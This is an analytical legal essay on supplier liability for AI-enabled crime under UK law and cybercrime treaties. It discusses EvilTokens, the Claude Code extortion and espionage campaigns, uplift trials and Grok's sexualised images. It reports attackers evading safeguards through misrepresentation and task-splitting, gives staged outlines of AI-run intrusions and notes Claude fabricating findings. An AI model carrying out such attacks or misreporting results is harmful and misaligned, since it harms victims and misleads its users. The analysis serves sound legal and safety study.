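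Article 6 also has an exception for people whose purpose is not criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Section 3A has no equivalent. Often this makes no difference, because testing a computer with the owner's permission is not an offence, so a person who intends only that has no criminal intent. The omission matters more under the belief rule. Someone may publish a scanner purely to help defenders while believing that intruders will probably use it too. The treaty's exception would protect that person, but in Britain whether that person commits an offence depends on what "likely" means.

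United Nations negotiators agreed the text of a new cybercrime convention in August 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. A comparison in the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* shows that they still kept the Budapest test almost word for word. Article 11 of the UN text covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, requires criminal intent and exempts authorised testing. The changes are small. The UN text also prohibits obtaining a device, and it adds electronic signatures to the protected credentials. Both treaties let a country opt out of most of the article, but not the ban on distributing passwords and other credentials for criminal use.

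### Attack kits and chatbots sold to criminals

A seller of ready-made attack kits is guilty under either test. The Crown Prosecution Service cites the case of a teenager named Mudd, who wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic until they stopped working, used it himself and sold it to others. The program launched 1.7 million attacks, and after an appeal his sentence was 21 months' detention. Some sellers of similar programs advertise them as a way to test one's own website. That would be a good defence for a seller who checked that each customer owned the website, but not for one who sold to anybody and let them choose any target.

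Some criminals now sell chatbots in the same way. The sellers of WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023, attracted buyers by promising a chatbot without the usual safeguards. A more recent service, EvilTokens, helped criminals take over email accounts and steal money from the owners' businesses. Roberts (2026) describes it in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* as a do-it-yourself kit for phishing, or tricking people with deceptive messages.

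EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). A customer sent the victim a deceptive email containing a sign-in code. If the victim entered the code on a genuine sign-in page, the customer gained access to the account without a password. The service's AI then read the inbox, and the customer could use preset prompts to find discussions of bank transfers, identify the organisation's "money movers" and get suggestions for whom to impersonate. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

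The preset prompts are strong evidence of intent, because they are of little use to an honest customer. They also show why a wide range of abilities is a poor defence for the seller. The sellers chose the customers, the advertising and the features with crime in mind, even though a chatbot like WormGPT can probably write a birthday poem and the models behind EvilTokens could certainly summarise and translate ordinary emails. Their intent is enough under section 3A, and under the treaty they have adapted a general ability primarily for criminal use.

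Missing safeguards alone would be much weaker evidence of criminal intent. Security professionals sometimes want a model that will write attack code so they can test their own defences, and a developer who supplies one to them has no such intent.

Microsoft said that EvilTokens drew on several AI models. The treaty test separates the people who assembled the criminal service from the developers of those models, whose products had many other uses, and so does the British intent rule. It is less clear how the belief rule applies to the developers, particularly if one of them learned what a customer was building.

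### The scanner author and the chatbot developer

The developer of a network scanner easily passes the treaty test, since the program's main purpose is to map a network and the developer wants to help the people who run it. The developer of a general chatbot passes even more easily, because only a small part of what the chatbot does involves computer security and the developer trains it to refuse requests for malicious code. Neither supplier intends a crime, so the British intent rule does not cover them either.

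| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made attack kit | Narrow, mostly criminal | The seller, in advance | Some, if the seller runs the service | Easy, because withdrawing the kit costs honest people little |
| Network scanner | One task, useful to defenders and intruders | The user, who breaks in after the scan | None over downloaded copies | Impossible without stopping defenders' scans |
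| Chatbot sold to criminals | Possibly wide, but sold for crime | The system, at the customer's request | Yes, if the seller runs the service | Easy, by closing the service |
| General chatbot on its developer's servers | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, with mistakes in both directions |

A scanner such as Nmap shows an intruder where a weakness may be, but the intruder still needs a way to exploit it. A chatbot can write the program that does this. Neither treaty accounts for this difference. A system that can write a complete attack program can still fall outside Article 6 because it was not built primarily for that purpose.

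### When a few users among millions are criminals

The developer of a general chatbot is in a more difficult position under the belief rule, because it knows that some users will ask for help with hacking and that the safeguards will sometimes fail. Whether it believes its product is "likely to be used" for an offence depends on whether one considers all users together or each one separately.

If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 100,000 uses it to break into a computer, about 1,000 people will do so. If "likely" refers to the chance that at least one user will commit an offence, the developer is almost certain to meet the test. But if it refers to the chance that a particular user will, that chance is only 0.001%, far below the Home Office's 50%.

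Counting all the users together leads to absurd results. If one user in 100,000 is a criminal and users behave independently, the chance that at least one of them is a criminal passes 50% at about 69,000 users. Supplying the chatbot would then become a crime just because it gained customers, even though neither the product nor the typical customer had changed. Perl, web browsers and most operating systems would have failed this test long ago. This reading also fits poorly with the prosecutors' guidance, which counts a large number of users in the supplier's favour.

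Considering each supply separately makes more sense and fits how people talk about physical tools. A shopkeeper who sells 10,000 crowbars knows that a burglar will probably buy one, but does not believe that any particular crowbar is likely to be used in a burglary. If a customer asks which crowbar is best for forcing a neighbour's back door, the shopkeeper will believe that the one this customer buys is likely to be used that way.

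The same applies to a chatbot developer. Suppose an employee reads a conversation in which a customer asks for ransomware to use against a named hospital, and concludes that the customer means it. If the employee's managers know this and keep the account open, they can no longer rely on the millions of honest users, because they believe this one intends an attack. An automatic warning that nobody has read would probably not be enough, since it gives the company at most grounds for suspicion. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive not to read users' conversations, because they will form fewer beliefs about their users that way. A company that finds such a request can still protect itself by closing the account.

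Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, concludes that in the United States, by contrast, knowledge of a crime is generally not enough to convict a supplier, even when combined with indifference or assistance. The guide contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements and coached customers on how to evade the site's rules, and several of them were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. In Britain, a company that knowingly supplied a hacking program to a criminal could still be convicted, because the belief rule does not require the supplier to want the crime to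 succeed.

It is also unclear what a chatbot developer supplies. A developer that releases open weights supplies a file, which is plainly an article. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the user receives only its answers. An answer that contains a working attack program is electronic data and so could itself be an article, but usually nobody at the company has seen it or formed a belief about how somebody will use it.

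Another British offence more closely fits a developer who knows about misuse only in general terms. Under section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting one or more crimes, believing that at least one of them will be committed. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime* suggests this charge for people who help to trade illegal goods online. A chatbot developer may well believe that some user will commit a crime with the chatbot's help. But the Act provides a defence for people who act reasonably, and a developer with sensible safeguards and a useful product would have a good claim to it.

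### Prosecutions and reform in 2025 and 2026

No British prosecutor appears to have used section 3A against the developer of a general-purpose AI system in 2025 or 2026, and the official guidance on the section does not mention AI. In the closest case, London police arrested two men in September 2026 whom Microsoft described as alleged operators of the EvilTokens service, and released them on bail while the investigation continued. Greig reports that the police suspected them of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, which is a separate offence from the one in section 3A.

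Making or supplying articles for fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A, and the Crown Prosecution Service says prosecutors may prefer the charge with the higher sentence when hacking leads to fraud. Courts may therefore never decide how section 3A applies to the most serious sellers of criminal chatbots.

Elsewhere, police have pursued the users of general chatbots. A 15-year-old in Japan faces charges over an attack on an anime company, allegedly carried out with software developed using ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). Australian police allege that a man used a chatbot to help write code for a breach of court data, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026).

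The British government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Computer Misuse Act, but the planned changes mainly concern researchers who access computers, not people who supply tools. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a proposed defence that would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the proposal leaves open whether a test by an AI agent would qualify.

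A separate measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, comes closer to covering developers. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products and services to one of its definitions to find out whether the bill covered chatbots, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026) describes another proposal, which would require proof that regulated AI services cannot carry out or support attacks.

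No useful general-purpose chatbot could meet that requirement if it were read literally. A system that can find a security flaw for a programmer to repair can also find it for an attacker, and one that can write a polite email from a finance director can help with phishing. A developer could show that it had made attacks harder by testing its safeguards and closing the accounts of people who misuse the system, but it could not prove that its product would never support an attack.

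## Two crimes committed with chatbots: Japan in 2023 and the Claude extortion campaign of 2025

Japan, like Britain, punishes people for making malicious software, even if they never attack anyone with it. On 27 May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki who had built a ransomware-like program with help from chatbots. It was the first arrest in Japan for making malicious software with generative AI, according to the security company Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024).

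Hayashi's program never harmed anyone. Fifteen months after his arrest, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding system, Claude Code, to steal data from hospitals, government bodies and other organisations and demand money for keeping it private.

### Ryuki Hayashi's unfinished program

Hayashi was a former factory worker who had never studied information technology or worked for a technology company, according to the Japanese magazine Friday. The Japan Times reported that he learned online how to question chatbots so that they would help him. He told police that he wanted to make money from ransomware and "thought I could do anything if I asked AI".

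In March 2023 he questioned several AI systems from his home computer and phone, without revealing what he was making, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems*. He got information on encrypting files and demanding a ransom, and combined it into one program. He said the work took less than six hours, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*.

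The indictment described code that would encrypt particular files and display a demand for cryptocurrency. But police believed Hayashi had failed to obtain another program he needed to use it. They found the code only because they had arrested him in March 2024 for getting a SIM card with false identification and seized a computer from his home.

The Tokyo District Court convicted Hayashi on 25 October 2024. It sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he would normally avoid prison if he did not reoffend. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. The program's failure was no defence, and he had already admitted what he meant to do with it.

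News reports of the case mention no charge against the developer of any AI system Hayashi used, and it is unclear which developers those were. Prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT", which might mean an imitation or a third-party service that passed his requests to OpenAI's model. Trend Micro notes that criminals sell services of the second kind, which add prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. If he used one, its operator would be easier to blame than OpenAI.

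### Where Hayashi's code came from

Reports differ on what the chatbots gave him. The Japan Times wrote that he combined "designs of illegal malware programs" obtained through AI tools. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relayed a Japanese newspaper's account that he used illegal source code obtained with those tools. The Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024) reported that he had used an AI system to extract information from an existing malicious program.

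Translation may explain some of the disagreement, but the disagreement still affects the question of who made the harmful thing. If the systems wrote new code, they did part of a programmer's job, whereas if they repeated someone else's published code, they were closer to a search engine. The distinction is not sharp, because a model trained on public code can produce a program very similar to one in its training data without copying it exactly. By every account, though, Hayashi had to work out which parts he needed and put them together, and he did not finish.

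Later Japanese suspects got further. Trend Micro describes the February 2025 arrest of three teenagers accused of using their own program to log in to a mobile phone company's system and reselling the phone lines they obtained. They allegedly used a chatbot to speed up the work. The 15-year-old accused of attacking an anime company allegedly used a program to cancel about 46,000 accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026).

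### The extortion campaign run with Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. An agent can run a command itself, read the result and choose the next command, whereas a chatbot might tell a user which command to type. Programmers use Claude Code to write and repair software, but the same process also works for breaking into a network.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The criminal got round the safeguards by misrepresenting the work as legitimate, and then used Claude Code at five stages:

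1. Finding targets: it scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country and type of technology.
2. Breaking in: it gave help during live intrusions, collected passwords and identified the most important machines on a network.
3. Writing malicious code: it produced attack programs and disguised them, trying other methods when security software detected them.
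4. Stealing data: it extracted medical, financial and personal records and organised them by how the criminal could make money from them.
5. Extortion: it analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote a separate note for each one.

The notes included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though some were higher. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as ordinary ransomware does. Claude Code also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in it.

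The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which it treated as guidance. Anthropic said the system still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

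Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not name the criminal or the victims, or report whether anyone paid. The ransom notes and plans it published are simulations based on the originals. The list of stages is probably reliable, because the company could examine what its own system had done, but the amount of harm is much less certain.

Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts and began building a filter for this kind of activity. But its power to stop a customer depended on how well it could detect what that customer was doing, and the accounts stayed open long enough for the criminal to target 17 organisations.

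### The espionage campaign and the 80–90% figure

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected another operation using Claude Code and attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

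The attackers had built a program that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

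Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. The company based the estimate on the number and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed. It also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

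Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept. She called the operation "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and thought existing software could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them.

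Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part, and that people did it. The 80–90% figure appears to leave that work out, because it covers only the tactical work of the attacks. Klein estimated that the whole operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

Even an exact percentage would not show how much difference Claude made. A network scanner does nearly all the work of a scan, but an intruder who lost one scanner would download another. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Klein's estimate of ten people is more useful than the percentage because it at least compares the operation with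 one done without AI.

### Breadth, autonomy and speed

Hayashi also used general-purpose systems, but mainly for technical information. The extortion campaign used a much wider range of Claude's abilities. An ordinary ransomware kit can encrypt a hospital's files, but it cannot read the hospital's accounts, estimate what the hospital can afford and write a threatening letter about its legal obligations. A criminal could previously have found a person or a program for each of those jobs. In 2025 a single system did all of them, and it could use information from the accounts in the letter.

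The espionage group depended more on autonomy, the system's ability to continue without instructions at each step. Its framework mostly used free, standard security-testing tools, including scanners and password crackers. Claude operated these tools, interpreted their results and chose what to try next.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account holder's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques was only weakly related to the score, with a correlation of 0.27, which means that differences in one measure account for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the other.

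The espionage group scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Some low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because it had made the AI link the stages of an attack. They also found that the most dangerous attackers tended to use AI inside networks they had already entered, not just to prepare.

This is good evidence that using many techniques does not make an attacker dangerous, but weak evidence about the effect of the AI's breadth. Every account holder was using Claude, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened with a narrower system. Anthropic also devised the risk score itself, and the score depends partly on how much the model contributed to the harm.

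A better way to separate the three factors is to imagine the campaigns without each one in turn. Without autonomy, the extortionist would still have had expert advice, but would have had to type every command and pass every result back, much as Hayashi did. Without speed, the attacks would have been just as dangerous to each victim, but there would have been fewer victims in a month. Without breadth, the system could have scanned networks all night, but would have needed a person to examine anything else it found.

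Autonomy therefore seems to have mattered most, especially in the espionage campaign, but it depended on a wide range of abilities. An agent can only keep working alone if it can handle whatever comes next, which in a real break-in might be a database, a foreign-language email or an error message.

| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
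|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots Hayashi used | Wide | Shared: the systems supplied parts and Hayashi combined them | Unclear, as he used an "unofficial" service | Partial, because he hid his purpose |
| Claude Code in the extortion campaign | Very wide | The system, under the criminal's direction | Yes, and Anthropic closed the accounts | Partial, because honest security testers need the same abilities |
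| Claude Code in the espionage campaign | Very wide | The system, within a framework that people had built | Yes, and Anthropic closed the accounts | Partial, because each task looked legitimate by itself |

The people who planned the two crimes are still the obvious ones to blame, but the planner contributed less to the harm in 2025 than in 2023. Hayashi supplied the plan and did much of the assembly, while the extortionist could let Claude decide even the size of the ransom.

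### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who do not. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners complete a task with a chatbot, and 25 of another 100 complete it with a search engine. The chatbot's uplift is five percentage points. Researchers who looked only at the chatbot users might credit it with all 30 successes.

The comparison has to include search engines and existing criminal kits because people would still have them if the chatbot disappeared. Including them makes the chatbots look less important in Hayashi's case. Trend Micro notes that criminals were already selling ransomware as a service to customers without advanced skills. Unlike Hayashi's program, a rented kit would probably have worked. But renting one means finding a criminal supplier, paying and hoping the supplier is honest, and a beginner might never do that.

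Search engines and older kits are a better baseline than other chatbots for judging what AI as a whole has changed. If five companies sold equally capable chatbots, each could say that its own made no difference, because a criminal could switch to one of the other four. Together, the five might still have made the crime much easier. A regulator deciding whether to restrict one product also needs to know what its competitors offer.

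Uplift can be measured by more than success. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth, and tries to estimate how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. This is difficult because a real crime happens only once, so investigators can see what the criminal did with Claude but have to guess what the same person would have done with a search engine.

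Researchers can avoid this guess by running a randomised trial. They assign volunteers by chance to work with or without AI, so the two groups should be similar in other respects, and then compare their results. However, the volunteers are not criminals, and the tasks are simulated.

### The biology trial

The largest public laboratory trial of this kind was in biology, where a major worry is that AI could help beginners make dangerous viruses. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and safety training, but no written procedures and nobody to teach them the techniques.

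The control group had the internet, including search engines and YouTube, but not AI. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that detect dangerous requests switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily have arisen by chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

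Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation.

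The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Its result also doesn't automatically apply to hacking. A person who learns from a chatbot how to keep cells alive must still do the work by hand, but an AI agent can run a program itself.

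### Hacking trials and the arrival of agents

The British government's AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial on hacking from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people of different skill levels three chains of hacking challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half of the participants could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

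The chatbots made little clear difference to how many people completed a whole chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without a chatbot. On the easiest chain, they raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical experience. Novices benefited most on the opening questions, which suggests that the chatbots mainly helped them get started.

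Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The RAND trial therefore tested AI closer to what ordinary customers use, while the biology trial tested models with some safeguards removed. A regulator needs both results because a criminal may get around the safeguards.

The RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), they report that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it needed no real knowledge of hacking and did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding. People using 2025 chatbots had struggled with the harder challenges even with eight hours.

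The contrast is too large to dismiss, even though this was not another randomised trial. The main change was that the agent no longer depended on a beginner to understand its advice and carry it out. Claude Code could read an error message and fix the problem, whereas a novice in the earlier trial could misunderstand the message and get stuck.

The challenges were still easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the computers. Sperisen and colleagues also note that a test of attackers leaves out how AI helps defenders. Even so, many organisations are slow to install security fixes, and the researchers think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

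Another measure is how long a human expert would need for a task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, tested models with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested in 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours. The length of task that models could complete at that rate had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. A trial that takes a year to run and publish can therefore describe models two doublings behind the current ones.

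### Newer models and lone attackers

The misuse that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 fits the RAND results better than those of the earlier trials. The company reported that the autonomous methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Attackers can now download free frameworks that perform many of the same tasks, so the hardest part of that campaign is no longer a serious obstacle.

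In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and research institutes. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university were part of another operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for unknown flaws in security products while the people running them were away.

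These cases show that an attacker no longer needs to understand every system involved. In several of the data thefts, people gave the AI a general goal and left it to examine the victim's network, write the necessary programs and keep trying until it had the data. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

The company found no malicious hacking with its more capable Claude Fable and Mythos models. Both have extra safeguards, and access to Mythos is restricted. The attackers in these cases used the company's older or less capable models. Holding back the newest model therefore does not remove the abilities criminals already use, though it may keep them from gaining more.

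Closing accounts has also become less effective. The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use an AI model and bill that customer for the use. Anthropic can disable a stolen key, but this also cuts off the honest customer until they replace it, and the attacker may have other keys. The company can identify the account behind a request without knowing who sent it, like Cox with its shared internet connections.

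## Grok and the ban on tools that make fake intimate images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X openly asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, whereas the criminals in the hacking cases had to disguise their requests. Grok produced these images on an enormous scale. Britain responded with a criminal offence aimed at suppliers of such tools. Ministers first planned to ban only apps with no other purpose. That ban would probably not have covered Grok, which also answers questions, writes code and draws harmless pictures.

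### The images on X

Musk announced a new image-editing feature for Grok in December 2025. Users sent instructions to Grok's account on X, and it produced altered photographs that other users could see. In a statement to the House of Commons on 12 January 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said there were reports of pictures of women in bikinis, tied up and gagged, with bruises and covered in blood. She also said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had found "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11.

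The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million photorealistic sexualised images in the 11 days after the launch, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Forty-eight MPs cited these figures in a letter to Kendall, *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), but did not explain how the group had reached them.

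The figure of three million is an estimate, and it is not a count of crimes. Julia Lopez, the opposition's technology spokesperson, told the Commons that some of the pictures were in a legal grey area and that many were degrading but not criminal. It is also hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 18. But even if the true total were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have been making 19 such images a minute, far too many for the company to overlook.

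X's Safety account first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This is the hammer argument again, which holds the user responsible for the harm. But Grok made the picture, using only a photograph and a few words from the user.

X then allowed only paying subscribers to create and edit images through the Grok account, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Kendall called this insulting to victims and accused X of "monetising abuse". Lopez explained it more favourably, saying that payment gives the company a name and bank details, which makes it easier to identify anyone who misuses the tool. Westminster Brief's *Social Media* reports that one speaker in the House of Lords found X's argument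 on this point reasonably persuasive.

Identifying customers probably deters some of them. But a subscriber who doesn't expect a police investigation can still make the image, and by the time anyone traces the subscriber, the person in the photograph has already been harmed. The paywall also showed how much control X had kept, since the company took only days to change who could use Grok's image tools.

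### How the British ban changed

British law already covered much of what the users did. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was a crime, even if it was made with AI, and from 6 February 2026 so was creating or requesting one. The government wanted a further offence for the people who make and supply the tools.

Kendall promised to ban "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. She told the Commons technology committee that the ban would cover only apps with no other purpose. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that it might not cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). The Revenge Porn Helpline raised a similar concern in SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps*, predicting that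 suppliers would stay on the market by claiming that undressing people was not a primary feature of their products.

A sole-purpose ban would have been easy to evade, because the maker of an undressing app could add a button that puts sunglasses on people. In this respect the proposal resembled the rule in Cox on services tailored to infringement. The ban would also have missed Grok, the product with the greatest reach, which X users could use without searching for a disreputable app. Kendall said X had 19 million users in Britain.

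There was still a good reason for caution, because a ban on supplying anything that could produce a fake nude would have included ordinary photo editors. Parallel Parliament records that two days after Kendall's statement, a minister told Parliament that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the government therefore thought most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use".

The government published a different test on 23 February, without the words "sole purpose". Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, wrote that the offence would cover every kind of intimate image generator, including websites, AI models and bots. The two ministers described it as a response to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led a review of pornography. Levitt told the House of Lords on 2 March that, to be covered, a tool must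 be made or supplied for generating such images, "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026).

### What section 66I prohibits

Parliament enacted the offence in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which inserts section 66I into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It came into force in England and Wales on 29 June 2026.

A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. These are images that look like real photographs or films of an adult in an intimate state but are at least partly fake. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. Because this includes services, the offence can apply to a model that runs on its developer's servers, which is much less certain under the hacking-tools offence.

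Whether someone supplies a thing "for use as" a generator depends on what a reasonable person would think after considering all the circumstances. The supplier's private intentions do not decide this, so someone who sells an app called Undress Her cannot avoid liability just by saying he meant it for another purpose. The Act does not list the circumstances, but they presumably include the advertising, any preset buttons, what customers mostly do with the product and what the supplier knows about it.

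A supplier who meets this test has a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. The prosecution does not have to prove that the safeguards were poor. The defence fails if the supplier took only some of the reasonable steps.

Under the offence, a tool can be a generator even if everyone depicted has agreed, but the defence concerns only images made without consent. Suppose a company sells adult performers a service for making fake nudes of themselves. It is supplying a generator, so it would need the defence. It would have a good chance of succeeding if it checked that each customer was the person in the photograph.

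The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a year more than for supplying hacking tools. The court can impose a fine instead or as well. A developer sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too.

Internet providers are exempt when they merely carry data. A website that stores a generator uploaded by a user is exempt as long as it doesn't know what the file is, and it stays exempt if it promptly removes the file once it finds out. This matters to sites that host open-weight models for download.

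Safeguards therefore matter much more here than in copyright cases such as Grokster. Under section 66I, two companies could supply equally capable image generators for the same use, and only the company without proper safeguards would be guilty.

### Four products under section 66I

An undressing app is the easiest case. Its name, advertising and single button all show that it is for making fake intimate images. Its supplier could hardly claim to have taken every reasonable step to prevent such images when they are all that customers pay for.

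A traditional photo editor is almost as easy a case. Someone with enough skill can use it to paste a face onto a naked body, and the definition of a generator covers a thing for "facilitating" the creation of such images. But a reasonable person would say that the company supplies the editor for retouching photographs, so the prosecution fails without anyone needing to consider safeguards. The answer could change if the company added a tool for removing clothes, because a court might judge that tool separately from the rest of the editor, as in the Nvidia case.

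The developer of a general image model might block requests to undress people, check finished pictures for nudity and close the accounts of users who keep trying. Some users will get past these measures, but the developer should still not be liable, because a reasonable person would not think it supplies the model for making fake nudes. If a court disagreed, the developer could still rely on the defence, which requires only reasonable steps.

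The same model with weak safeguards is the difficult case. On a narrow reading of section 66I, a company supplies a general image model for making pictures, and fake nudes are a misuse of it. The company would then be innocent however careless it had been, because the court would not need to consider the defence. On a broader reading, a company that knows its model is producing thousands of fake nudes an hour and leaves it running is supplying it for that use among others.

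The broader reading seems better. It fits Levitt's statement that the use need not be the primary one. It also lets the defence apply to more cases, since the maker of a dedicated undressing app could rarely use it. But even on the narrower reading, the defence would help the service for adult performers, and criminal courts are reluctant to resolve a real ambiguity against the defendant. A minister's explanation in a debate is also weaker evidence than the words of the Act, which could have mentioned general-purpose systems but did not.

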